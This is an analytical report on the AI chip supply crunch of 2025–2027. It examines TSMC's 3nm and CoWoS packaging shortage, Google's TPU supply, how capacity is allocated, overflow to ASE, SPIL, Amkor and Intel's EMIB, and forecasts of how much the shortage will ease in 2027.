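No comparable public breakdown by customer exists for 3nm wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates how many of the wafers go to AI as a whole, and TrendForce sells its breakdown by client. In September, Chen, citing supply-chain sources, reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Apple needs little CoWoS, so its dominance must be mostly in wafers.

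### Was Google late?

TrendForce's only explanation for Google's shortage is "delays in securing critical components", which could mean that Google ordered too late or that it ordered on time and the parts came late. The comparison with Nvidia suggests that TrendForce meant late orders.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has confirmed that it was short of computing power. In October 2025 its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors to expect a tight balance of supply and demand into 2026. In February 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed power, land and supply chains among the limits on its growth. Neither said that Google had ordered TPU parts too late. A company can also be short of computing power because it lacks electricity for new data centres, even if it has enough chips.

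Google's demand for TPUs also changed during 2025. Until then, it had built them mainly for its own services and for cloud customers who rented them. In October 2025, Google and the AI company Anthropic announced that Anthropic would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come into use in 2026. That December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said Anthropic had placed two orders for TPU systems, worth $10 billion and $11 billion, with the second due for delivery in late 2026.

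An order of a million accelerators with two large dies each would need about 47,600 3nm wafers on the assumptions used earlier, and 62,500 CoWoS wafers at 16 interposers to a wafer. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that about 90,000 CoWoS wafers would go to TPUs in 2026. Delivering the full million that year would have raised Google's CoWoS needs by 69%, but it would have added only about 5% to the work of TSMC's CoWoS lines.

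TSMC could not have built new capacity for such an order in time. Packaging machines take seven to nine months to arrive, so machines ordered at the end of October 2025 would have reached the factory between late May and late July 2026 and would still have needed installation and testing. A new 3nm factory takes years to build. Google could have received extra wafers in early 2026 only if TSMC had unbooked wafers or another customer gave some up.

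This suggests a different explanation from TrendForce's. Google may have ordered on time for the demand it expected, and demand then rose after it was too late to book more. Both explanations lead to the same shortage but imply different lessons. A company that ordered late could order earlier next time, but one surprised by demand could have avoided a shortage only by booking parts for customers it did not yet have and accepting the loss if they never came.

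Nvidia's commitments were flat in the first half of 2025 and began to climb between August and October, when Anthropic's TPU orders were also taking shape. Nvidia was reacting to much the same surge in demand at much the same time, so the timing of the surge doesn't easily excuse Google. Nvidia then committed about another $45 billion in the next three months. It was adding to a far larger base, so it could have absorbed a forecasting error of a given size more easily. TPU orders would have had to start rising months before Nvidia's to get ahead of them.

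Google's dependence on design partners may also have slowed it down. Broadcom turns Google's TPU designs into finished layouts and arranges their production, and MediaTek does similar work on some versions. TSMC therefore often hears about Google's needs through another company. On the April call, TSMC's C.C. Wei described the cloud companies mainly as "customers' customers". Nvidia deals with TSMC directly, so it can change an order without first renegotiating with a partner that also serves other clients.

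Broadcom is an experienced buyer and one of TSMC's large customers, so it very likely knew how to reserve wafers. In March 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Broadcom expected to sell more than $100 billion of AI chips in 2027 and had secured the supplies to do so. This is the company's own assurance, and it concerns 2027, while TrendForce was writing about 2026. Even so, it fits poorly with the idea that Google and its suppliers had not learned to book ahead. Broadcom's reservations also cover other customers' chips, so Google may not get all the capacity it wants from them.

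On this evidence, the surge in demand after the booking window best explains Google's shortage. Late orders would also explain it, but TrendForce gives no order dates, and even Nvidia, the early buyer, did most of its extra booking from autumn 2025 onward, according to its filings. Design partners could have made the shortage worse without causing it. The remaining possibility is that TSMC favored Nvidia over Google when it allocated capacity.

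### Did TSMC play favourites?

On the April call, Wei said that TSMC wanted to support "all our customers across all platforms", then promised, before anyone had asked, that it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites".

In TSMC's accounts, "platforms" are markets such as smartphones, high-performance computing and cars. Wei may have wanted to reassure phone and car makers that TSMC would not abandon them for AI companies, as much as to settle any complaint between Google and Nvidia. The promise also leaves open how TSMC divides its wafers when demand exceeds supply.

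Two rules that both sound fair can give very different results. Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers. Company A orders 80 in January. Company B orders 20 in January and 30 more in June.

| Rule | Company A receives | Company B receives |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80 | 20 |
| Equal percentage of each order | 61.5 | 38.5 |

Neither rule depends on who the companies are, so TSMC could truthfully call either one impartial. Under the first rule, A gets everything it ordered while B gets 40%. Nvidia could therefore do much better than Google without favouritism if it booked earlier.

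Nvidia's 60% share of CoWoS is therefore not enough to tell whether TSMC favours Nvidia, because Nvidia's share of the orders could be higher, lower or the same. To test Wei's statement, one would need to compare the orders, order dates and wafer deliveries of customers who ordered similar products at the same time. TSMC treats this information as confidential.

TSMC checks customers' orders against its own forecast. If it thinks a customer has ordered too much, TSMC has reason to plan for less. This is a sensible defence against inflated orders, but even without explicitly favouring anyone, it helps customers with a long record of accurate forecasts and may hurt a customer whose demand has suddenly jumped for good reason.

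The reports from September show that allocation can change within a year. According to Chen, TSMC adjusted its plans after large customers changed their orders and how they divide chipmaking and packaging among suppliers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had sent TSMC more finished AI chip designs, so its chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, received more 3nm capacity. A customer outside the two largest could therefore still gain wafers during the shortage. But a new design takes months to manufacture, so much of Annapurna's added capacity would probably produce finished chips in 2027.

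Chen also linked the changes to MediaTek and Google's TPU. MediaTek works on some TPUs, so part of the shift may reflect Google moving work between its partners, which would change each partner's share without increasing Google's total by the same amount.

AMD has reduced its dependence on 3nm by designing the main dies of its 2026 accelerators for 2nm, but it still needs CoWoS and uses 3nm for other dies in the package. Microsoft introduced its own 3nm accelerator, Maia 200, in January 2026 but relies heavily on Nvidia for the rest of its supply. Nvidia's reservations therefore help Microsoft get GPUs, but Microsoft must compete with them for capacity to make its own chips. Google is in the same position whenever a shortage of TPUs leads it to buy GPUs.

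## Where did the orders that TSMC could not package go?

A customer that cannot get enough CoWoS from TSMC has three ways to finish its chips. TSMC can keep the order and pass some packaging steps to a contractor. The customer can buy wafers of processor dies from TSMC and have a contractor do all the packaging. Or it can redesign the package for another technology, which in 2026 mostly meant Intel's EMIB. TrendForce's April release lists Amkor, SPIL, EMIB and FOEB together, but a contractor with free machines can take over some steps within months, while a customer that redesigns for Intel may wait a year or more.

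### Work for the contractors

Contractors such as ASE and SPIL have long done some of the last stage of CoWoS, mounting the units on their substrates. This helps TSMC only partly, because if its machines can attach dies to 125,000 wafers a month, it cannot ship more than that, however many companies do the mounting. Outsourcing the mounting does free some clean-room space, which TSMC can use for more die-attaching machines.

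TSMC has started to make longer commitments to these partners. According to *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026), it signed a 10-year agreement with Amkor to expand their advanced packaging work in Arizona. In October, TSMC found another company to help with CoWoS, apparently the American foundry GlobalFoundries, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026).

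A customer can also have a contractor do all the packaging of its TSMC wafers, but the contractor then needs a supply of interposers. In September AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and large cloud companies were turning to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specialises in older processes. UMC presumably makes the interposers, which don't need the newest machines.

DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that server CPU orders are also gradually going to ASE, SPIL and Amkor for "CoWoS-like" packaging, because TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and it serves accelerator customers first. CPUs are a sensible product to move because most of them use no HBM, so the contractor has fewer fine connections to make and the silicon lost in a failed package costs less.

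If DIGITIMES is right about this priority, TSMC chooses between accelerators and CPUs when it allocates packaging. C.C. Wei's promise that TSMC does not play favourites may still hold among accelerator designers.

Customers who came late to TSMC also found queues at the contractors. Capacity there had been tightening since late 2025, and orders quickly filled what the contractors added in 2026, according to *AI fuels OSAT pricing power as chip packaging orders fill through 2027* (Wang, 2026). Several chip designers responded by reserving capacity, as Nvidia had done at TSMC. In *ASE sees AI demand stretching packaging capacity into 2030* (Wang, 2026), ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, says that demand almost immediately absorbed the capacity ASE had built over the past few years.

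*AI packaging race heats up* (Wang, 2026) puts planned investment by Taiwan's packaging and testing contractors at $14.6 billion. TSMC set aside 10–20% of its 2026 budget, or $6–13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. The contractors' total presumably includes a lot of ordinary packaging and testing, so they aren't necessarily adding more CoWoS-like capacity than TSMC.

### FOCoS, FOEB and panels

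The contractors also have their own packaging technologies. ASE's is FOCoS (Fan-Out Chip on Substrate). "Fan-out" means that thin layers of polymer and copper, called redistribution layers, spread a die's tightly packed contacts over a wider area. In FOCoS, these layers also connect the processor, memory and input/output dies to one another, so ASE doesn't need a silicon interposer.

TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that ASE has gone from three or six layers to twelve. ASE says FOCoS fits about 50 times as many connections as flip-chip packaging, and over 200 times as many in a version with silicon bridges. Flip-chip packaging, in which the die sits directly on an ordinary substrate, is a low baseline, and these multiples don't show how FOCoS compares with CoWoS.

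SPIL's FOEB (Fan-Out Embedded Bridge) places small silicon bridges within the redistribution layers where two dies need a dense connection, so it closely resembles CoWoS-L. FOCoS without bridges resembles CoWoS-R. These similarities should make it easier to move a product from TSMC to SPIL or ASE than to Intel, though the customer would still have to check the design against the contractor's rules and retest it.

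Another Taiwanese contractor, Powertech, builds fan-out packages on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* (Han, 2026) reports that customers including AMD and Broadcom have already booked most of the planned capacity. Powertech aims for mass production by mid-2027, so these bookings did not ease the 2026 shortage.

### How Intel's EMIB works

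EMIB stands for Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge. Intel makes the bridges by building a few layers of fine copper wiring on a silicon wafer and cutting the wafer into pieces a few millimetres long. The bridges contain no transistors.

The substrate maker then cuts a shallow cavity into the upper layers of the substrate wherever two dies will meet, and fixes a bridge inside. It covers the bridge with insulating film, drills down to the bridge's contacts and plates the holes with copper. After it finishes the top layer, the bridges lie just below the surface.

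The packaging plant then turns the processor dies and HBM stacks face down and solders them directly onto the substrate. Each die has closely spaced contacts along the edges that sit over a bridge, and more widely spaced contacts elsewhere. A signal for the neighbouring die goes down into the bridge, across it and up again. Other signals pass through the substrate's ordinary wiring.

In the original EMIB, the bridge sits directly under the edge of the die and blocks the shortest path for power from below, so the current has to go around it. The longer path loses more voltage, especially with newer memory and processors, which draw more current. EMIB-T solves this with through-silicon vias (the T in its name), which carry power straight up through the bridge to the die.

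EMIB saves a great deal of wafer area because it needs no interposer, not even the moulded kind that holds the bridges in CoWoS-L. Intel uses 12 bridges in a package 80 millimetres square and 20 in one 120 millimetres square, according to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026). If each bridge measured 40 square millimetres, the formula used earlier for processor dies gives about 1,660 bridges per wafer, enough for 83 of the larger packages. Only five CoWoS interposers fit on a wafer at 9.5 reticles, which is close to the size of Intel's package.

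### EMIB compared with CoWoS

| | CoWoS | EMIB-T |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring between dies | Across the interposer; densest in silicon | Only where there is a bridge |
| Largest size in production, late 2026 | 5.5 reticles, in volume | 9 reticles, first units |
| Planned sizes | 9.5 reticles in 2027, 14 in 2028 | More than 12 reticles in 2028 |
| Yield | Above 98%, according to TSMC | No figure; Intel says substrate yield is ahead of its year-end target |
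| Cost | About $1,890 for a Rubin-sized package | Potentially lower, if yields are similar |
| Main places of packaging | Taiwan | Malaysia and the United States |

CoWoS has an advantage over EMIB in wiring. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) explains that the limited area and wiring density of EMIB's bridges restrict how much data they can carry. Signals in EMIB also travel further and arrive slightly later. TrendForce therefore expected EMIB to attract cloud companies that design their own accelerators, and Nvidia and AMD to stay with CoWoS for their fastest products. A company that designs a chip for its own software can sometimes accept a slower link between dies if it knows the software won't slow down much.

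Intel has started making a package with nine reticles of dies on a substrate 120 millimetres square. According to 권, Seok-hee Lee, who runs advanced packaging at Intel Foundry, said no other company had begun to produce one that large. TSMC plans a 9.5-reticle package for 2027, so Intel's lead in size may not last long.

In the longer term, Intel wants to build packages 240 millimetres square with more than 200 bridges. An interposer of that size could not be cut from a 300-millimetre wafer, because its diagonal would be 339 millimetres. Substrate makers use panels instead, and four substrates of this size would fit on the 510-by-515-millimetre panel in the earlier example.

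Large packages are hard to keep flat. TrendForce argues that EMIB lowers the risk of warping because it replaces the big interposer with a few small pieces of silicon. But the processor dies and HBM are also silicon, and EMIB attaches them directly to a substrate that expands at a different rate, so the package can still warp. At the same curvature, a 120-millimetre package bows 2.25 times as far as an 80-millimetre one.

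More bridges also mean more chances of a fault. If the substrate maker embeds each bridge correctly 99% of the time, 82% of substrates with 20 bridges will have no faulty bridges, compared with 13% of substrates with 200. Even at 99.9% per bridge, almost one in five of the largest substrates would fail. Makers can test the substrate before anyone attaches a die, so these faults waste glass, film and bridges but no processors or memory.

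Lee said that Intel's substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target and that he saw no obstacle in reliability. He gave no percentage, and substrate yield doesn't count packages that fail after the dies are attached, which are the expensive failures. TSMC's yield figures of more than 98% are also company claims, but they cover products that several customers are already buying.

The value of EMIB's lower cost depends on its yield. Suppose that an accelerator's dies and memory cost $6,000, and that CoWoS costs $1,890 with a yield of 98%. Each working accelerator then costs $8,051. If EMIB cost half as much as CoWoS, it would match that figure at a yield of 86%:

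($6,000 + $945) / 0.86 ≈ $8,076

A shortage of parts raises the yield that EMIB needs to compete with CoWoS. Suppose that the customer has a fixed number of dies and memory stacks and sells each accelerator for $30,000, so every failure loses it a sale. For each set of parts, CoWoS brings in 0.98 × $30,000 − $1,890 = $27,510, and EMIB needs a yield of almost 95% to match that. So a company that can get CoWoS has a good reason to keep it, even at twice the price. The decision is much easier for a company that cannot get CoWoS, because even at an 80% yield, EMIB would turn 100 sets of parts into 80 accelerators, which are worth far more than the unused parts.

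Intel has a long record with the older forms of EMIB, which it has used in server processors, GPUs and programmable chips from Altera. 권 reports that Intel has shipped more than 150 million products with EMIB-M, a version whose bridges contain capacitors to steady the power supply, or Foveros, its technology for stacking dies. Because the figure combines the two, it is unclear how many of the products contain EMIB, and Foveros is used in laptop processors, which sell in large numbers. Few of the products would have resembled a nine-reticle accelerator with HBM.

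Intel has made some progress on that gap. In August TrendForce judged that EMIB had yet to prove its performance and reliability at scale. By December Intel had validated HBM from all three memory makers for the nine-reticle package and had supplied customers with more than 20 test chips during the year. The first EMIB-T customer had also finished its design, and Intel was making the first units. The main test of EMIB's performance and reliability will be the increase in production in 2027.

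### Signed orders and reported talks

Microsoft has made the clearest public commitment to Intel's EMIB packaging, which it will use for chips that it designs for its Azure cloud. On 18 November 2026, Intel (2026) announced a wider collaboration with Microsoft on Azure that covers advanced packaging, Xeon server processors, memory efficiency and security. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, calls Microsoft the first company to commit publicly to EMIB.

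Microsoft and Intel have announced an agreement, but outsiders cannot tell how large it is because the announcement gives no contract value, quantity or expected revenue, as 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) points out. The deal also includes a long-term supply of Xeon processors, so packaging might be a small part of it. Microsoft's Maia 100 and Maia 200 accelerators both used CoWoS-S, so moving to EMIB is a change of supplier.

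Amazon Web Services and Cisco are also Intel Foundry customers, according to 권, but they may be buying wafers, packaging or both. Intel has not named the company behind the first EMIB-T product.

Google is an obvious candidate, though the reports cited here don't confirm it. In November 2025 TrendForce wrote that Google planned to use EMIB in a TPU due in 2027 and that Meta was considering it for its own accelerators. TrendForce based this on its own research, not on an announcement by Google. A 2027 product would need first units at about the end of 2026. Seven months after TrendForce's report, *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel* (Li, 2026) described Google and Nvidia as only "exploring" Intel as a possible backup for manufacturing and packaging.

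Nvidia has other reasons to talk to Intel because it owns part of the company. *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins* (Chen, 2026) lists Nvidia, SoftBank and the US government among Intel's recent investors. A shareholder gains if others believe Intel can win large customers, so reports of Nvidia's interest are weaker evidence than a purchase would be.

| Customer | Supplier | Work | Status |
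|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Amkor | Advanced packaging in Arizona | 10-year agreement signed |
| Microsoft | Intel | EMIB for Azure chips | Long-term agreement signed; quantity not public |
| Unnamed company | Intel | First EMIB-T product | First units in production |
| AMD and Broadcom | Powertech | Panel packaging | Capacity reportedly booked; production by mid-2027 |
| Server CPU designers | ASE, SPIL and Amkor | CoWoS-like packaging | Orders reportedly moving |
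| Google | Intel | EMIB for a 2027 TPU | Reported plan |
| Meta | Intel | EMIB for its accelerators | Reportedly under consideration |
| Nvidia | Intel | Backup manufacturing and packaging | Reported talks |

Most of the firm commitments are for production in 2027 or later. When TrendForce published its release in the spring of 2026, EMIB-T was of little help to customers who couldn't get CoWoS. They depended mainly on contractors, whose capacity was also filling up.

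Intel's accounts don't yet show whether outside customers are buying EMIB. Its foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). But that figure includes work for Intel's other divisions and combines chipmaking with packaging.

TrendForce reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors on the second-quarter call that the company was focused on bringing EMIB-T to high-volume production to support its customers' increases in 2027. In December Intel repeated that it would expand production in 2027. It has not published a target in packages or wafers, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it has succeeded.

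### Why TSMC welcomed a rival

On TSMC's July 2026 call, Arthur Lai of Macquarie told Wei that Intel's EMIB-T was gaining ground and asked how TSMC would react. Wei replied that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the alternative, said it looked good "according to the newspaper", and hoped Intel would succeed and take over some of TSMC's load.

His reason was that extra packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. An accelerator that Intel packages can still contain processor dies from TSMC. By the earlier estimates, TSMC earns about $1,160 from the 3nm dies in each accelerator. A customer that cannot package those dies will eventually stop ordering them.

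TSMC loses no packaging revenue when Intel packages its excess orders, as long as TSMC's own lines are full. Suppose TSMC can package 100 accelerators and customers want 115. If Intel packages the other 15, TSMC still sells 100 packages, and it sells dies for 115 accelerators instead of 100. Intel pays for the extra packaging lines and bears the loss on them if demand for AI falls.

Wei's argument is weaker for 3nm in 2026, because TSMC had no spare 3nm wafers to sell. More packaging would have let some customers use dies they already had, but TSMC could not have made many more dies. The argument is stronger for 2nm, where TSMC is rapidly increasing production, and for the years after its new 3nm factories open. For example, the compute die in Microsoft's latest accelerator, Maia 300, uses N2P, a version of TSMC's 2nm process. If Microsoft had Intel package a chip like this, TSMC would still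 get the wafer order.

TSMC's interests would change once it had packaging capacity to spare, because it would then lose a substantial sale each time a customer chose Intel. It receives about $1,890 for packaging a Rubin-sized accelerator, more than the estimated $1,160 for the dies. TrendForce mentions reports that TSMC is developing its own "EMIB-like" technology, which suggests that it doesn't intend to leave this market to Intel.

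Intel also wants to make the wafers. Chen describes its goal as a single platform for advanced chipmaking, packaging and testing. A customer that has worked with Intel on EMIB may be more willing to try an Intel process for its next processor. If that happened often, TSMC would lose the wafer sales that Wei expects to gain. He has said changing foundries takes about five years, so he may think the risk is distant enough to accept.

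Lai also asked whether TSMC would help if a customer ran into trouble with EMIB-T. Wei answered that TSMC would do whatever it could for its customers' business. That help could matter if an accelerator fails after assembly, because the fault might lie in TSMC's die, the memory maker's stack, the substrate or Intel's soldering, and engineers from competing companies would have to share data to find it.

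### How large is the overflow?

DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), dated 19 November, forecasts that 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators will ship worldwide in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them. TSMC would therefore package 22.3 million, and other companies would package about 3.7 million, or one in seven.

The contractors' capacity is usually counted in wafers. The number of wafers needed for the 3.7 million packages depends on the size of the interposer.

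| Assumed interposer size | Packages per wafer | Wafers needed per year | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 16 | 231,000 | 19,200 |
| 5.5 reticles | 9 | 410,000 | 34,200 |

If contractors packaged all 3.7 million with CoWoS-like methods, they would need 19,000 to 34,000 wafers a month, before allowing for faulty units. That equals 15–27% of TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. Every package that Intel makes with EMIB reduces the number of wafers needed, because EMIB uses no interposer wafers.

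These figures measure the work contractors would have to do, not the capacity they have. DIGITIMES expects both ASE and Amkor to expand, and the capacity of ASE and SPIL to pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027. Server processors will take up part of that capacity. If each CPU needs a 3.3-reticle interposer, every million CPUs a year will use another 5,200 wafers a month.

Contractors are doing more of the work than the one-seventh figure suggests. The forecast counts only accelerators, so it leaves out the CPUs that have moved to contractors. It also presumably counts packages that a contractor helped to finish as TSMC's.

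In another respect, 3.7 million may be too high, because TSMC could not have packaged all of these accelerators even with unlimited capacity. US export controls keep some Chinese designers, most notably Huawei, from using TSMC, so they have to find packaging in China. If DIGITIMES includes their chips in its world total, the 3.7 million includes orders that TSMC could not have taken. Some customers may also choose EMIB because they want a larger package or a second supplier, and would do so without a shortage.

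The market is still large enough to matter to Intel. At $17,000 a wafer, the price Epoch AI assumes for CoWoS-L, packaging 3.7 million accelerators would bring in $3.9 billion to $7 billion a year. If Intel packaged half of them at similar prices, it would take in $2 billion to $3.5 billion. Its foundry division's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to almost $27 billion a year, so EMIB would add 7–13%. Intel would probably have to charge less than TSMC to win customers, which would make the gain smaller.

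### The value of packaging in the United States

TrendForce cites US production as one reason buyers are interested in Intel. The US government wants more of the supply chain at home, and cloud companies might want protection in case an earthquake or blockade closes factories in Taiwan. Packaging has been a weak point in efforts to move production to the US. I-Connect007 reported in October 2025 that the Blackwell dies Nvidia had begun making in Arizona that year still had to go to Taiwan for final assembly.

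Work that moves to EMIB could still be done outside the United States. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, but its newest investment is in Penang, Malaysia, where 권 reports that it will spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment and automation. Construction there is 99% complete, and a new assembly and test plant that started operating in 2026 will hold its opening ceremony in January. A customer who wants American packaging has to ask for it, and may have to wait if the added capacity is in Penang.

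TSMC and the contractors are also moving closer to their American customers. In July Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the planned total to $265 billion. The money will pay for packaging and for chip factories at 2nm and below. Wei expected at least four more factories in all but gave no schedule. Amkor's 10-year agreement with TSMC is also for work in Arizona, and *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push* (Wang, 2026) lists ASE and SPIL among the contractors expanding overseas. Intel's American sites may therefore be an advantage for only a few years.

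An accelerator packaged in the United States would still depend on East Asia for most of its parts. Most HBM comes from South Korea and most T-glass from Japan, and two of the largest substrate makers are Japanese and Taiwanese. Processor dies made on TSMC's 2nm process also came from Taiwan in 2026. Having Intel package those dies moves packaging out of Taiwan but does not protect the supply of wafers.

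EMIB also puts more strain on the supply of substrates, which were already scarce. Only 16 substrates for packages 120 millimetres square fit on a standard panel, compared with 36 for packages 80 millimetres square, whoever makes the package. With EMIB, the substrate maker must also embed 20 bridges without a fault. Ibiden is adding capacity for Intel, but only from 2029, according to Chiang's October report. A company that moves to EMIB to avoid the queue for CoWoS could therefore have to wait for substrates instead.

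## Will the shortage ease in 2027?

TrendForce forecast that the packaging shortage would "begin to ease slightly by 2027" because orders were overflowing to other suppliers and TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60%. The overflow matters less, since DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package about six in seven of the high-end accelerators that ship in 2027. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether TSMC's capacity can grow faster than demand.

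### Sixty percent of what?

If TrendForce counted from the end of 2025, when TSMC could process about 77,500 CoWoS wafers a month, its forecast implies about 124,000 a month, close to the 125,000 that Zeng reported as TSMC's target for the end of 2026. "By 2027" would then mean by the start of 2027, and the forecast would not cover growth during that year.

Counting from the end of 2026 gives a much higher figure, 204,000. That is 60% more than the midpoint of estimates for that date, which cluster between 125,000 and 130,000.

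TrendForce may also have compared whole years, since its paid report has a table of annual packaging capacity from 2023 to 2027. If capacity rose steadily during 2026, TSMC could process about 1.2 million wafers that year. To process 60% more in 2027, it would have to raise capacity to about 199,000 wafers a month by that December.

So two of the three starting points lead to roughly 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, and later reports agree. In July Chen wrote of "market chatter" that output would reach at least 200,000 in 2027. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays DIGITIMES's Chinese coverage, adds that equipment makers consider this a low target. These makers said TSMC had originally planned 110,000 for the end of 2026 and was now heading for more than 130,000. In November 三立新聞網 reported an analysts' forecast of 220,000 for the end of 2027, but the analysts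 discuss CoWoS together with SoIC, so their figure may cover both.

| Estimate for the end of 2027 | Wafers per month | Growth from 130,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's target, according to equipment makers | 200,000 | 54% |
| Analysts' forecast, November 2026 | 220,000 | 69% |
| Optimistic forecasts, July 2026 | 240,000–260,000 | 85–100% |

This evidence doesn't prove what TrendForce meant, but it suggests that TSMC plans to grow by about 60% in 2027. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that crews were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new factories. TSMC had also told suppliers in early 2026 that it would need far more packaging equipment in 2027, so the plan predated TrendForce's release.

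Growth of 60% would be slower than in the previous three years, when TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity each year. Even with that growth, customers were still short at the end of 2026. Capacity at the end of 2026 may also be higher than most estimates. In July, the investment bank Mizuho raised its forecast for that date from 120,000 to 140,000 because of demand for server CPUs, according to TechNews. An increase from 140,000 to 200,000 would be only 43%.

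Capacity can also fall short at a later step, testing. On TSMC's July call, C.C. Wei said that some customers' products need more testing than before and that test machines had run short. TSMC moves money between chipmaking, packaging and testing as bottlenecks appear, which is why it gives only a broad range for its packaging budget.

### How many more accelerators?

Larger packages can use up all of the extra wafers. Suppose that the typical interposer grows from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles, roughly the step from Nvidia's Blackwell to Rubin, while wafer capacity grows by 60%. Measured by area alone,

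change in packages = 1.6 × 3.3 / 5.5 = 0.96

so TSMC would finish 4% fewer packages. The real loss would be greater, because larger rectangles waste more of a round wafer. A wafer holds 16 whole interposers at 3.3 reticles and nine at 5.5, which makes the result 1.6 × 9/16 = 0.90, or 10% fewer. TSMC would need 78% more wafers just to ship the same number of packages.

This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that every customer switches at once. Some 5.5-reticle packages were already in production in 2026, and many designs will stay smaller in 2027. The table shows results for different sizes and rates of capacity growth. It counts only whole interposers per wafer and ignores faulty units.

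| Change in interposer size | Packages if capacity grows 60% | Packages if capacity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | +60% | +100% |
| 5.5-reticle share of wafers rises from 30% to 70%, the rest staying at 3.3 | +28% | +60% |
| All move from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles | −10% | +13% |
| All move from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles | −11% | +11% |

DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC will package 22.3 million high-end accelerators in 2027, which helps narrow this range. If TSMC's capacity climbs from 125,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during the year, it can process 1.95 million wafers, so the forecast implies an average of 11.4 accelerators per wafer. That matches about 65% of wafers carrying 5.5-reticle interposers and the rest carrying 3.3-reticle ones. CPUs and networking chips will probably take some of the wafers, which would raise the average for the wafers left for accelerators.

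The growth in output from 2026 to 2027 depends on the mix of package sizes in 2026, which is not public. If TSMC had made only 3.3-reticle packages in 2026, it could have finished 19.4 million, and 22.3 million in 2027 would be an increase of 15%. If the 2026 mix had already been the same as in 2027, the increase would be 60%. The actual increase is probably between the two, since Rubin only began shipping in the second half of 2026.

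Supply will improve more when measured in computing power than in packages. If a 5.5-reticle accelerator does twice the work of a 3.3-reticle one, 10% fewer packages would provide 80% more computing power. The gain comes mostly from better dies and faster memory.

### Why panels will come too late

With CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), TSMC would build interposers on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026), a commentary in the Taiwanese press, describes a first version with panels 310 millimetres square. TSMC would support each panel on a sheet of glass during production and remove the glass afterwards. Later panels could measure 510 millimetres square or 750 by 620 millimetres.

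黃 estimates that packages use about 45% of a wafer's area and would use more than 80% of a panel's. Laying out the interposers directly, with the same unusable 3-millimetre rim as before, gives a slightly smaller gain:

| Interposer | Per wafer | Per 310 mm panel | Share of wafer used | Share of panel used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles, square | 9 | 16 | 60% | 79% |
| 9.5 reticles, square | 5 | 9 | 58% | 76% |
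| 14 reticles, square | 2 | 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 reticles, 86 × 140 mm | 3 | 6 | 51% | 75% |

Part of the gain comes from the panel's area, which is 36% larger than a wafer's, and the rest comes from the better fit. 黃's figure of four to seven times the area of a wafer applies only to the larger panels planned for later.

A panel would thus hold nearly twice as many of the interposers that TSMC expects to make in 2027 and 2028 as a round wafer does. But TSMC needs new equipment to process panels, because the machines in its CoWoS lines hold, coat, expose and grind round wafers. It also has to keep a wide, thin sheet flat through repeated heating. Customers then have to test their products on the new process.

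On TSMC's April call, Wei said the company was building a CoPoS pilot line and expected production "a couple of years later", or about 2028. In July, when asked about glass in packaging, he said a new line needed about another year to mature before TSMC could use it for customers' products. Even if all goes well, a line that matures in the summer of 2027 will make few packages that year. 张 reports that by October Wei was presenting CoPoS mainly as a way to control future costs.

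### How fast can demand grow?

Whether 200,000 wafers a month will be enough at the end of 2027 depends on demand, which analysts know less about than supply. TechSoda estimates a 10% gap at the end of 2026. With capacity at 125,000 wafers a month, demand would then be 137,500. The table shows how different rates of growth from that level compare with the 2027 capacity.

| Growth in demand during 2027 | Demand, wafers per month | Demand above capacity |
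|---|---|---|
| 45% | 199,000 | None |
| 57% | 216,000 | 8% |
| 70% | 234,000 | 17% |
| 100% | 275,000 | 38% |

The shortage would end only if demand grew by less than about 45%. In January, TSMC forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by a "mid- to high-50s" percentage each year for five years. If demand for packaging grew at that pace, the gap would narrow from 10% to about 8%, which would match TrendForce's "ease slightly".

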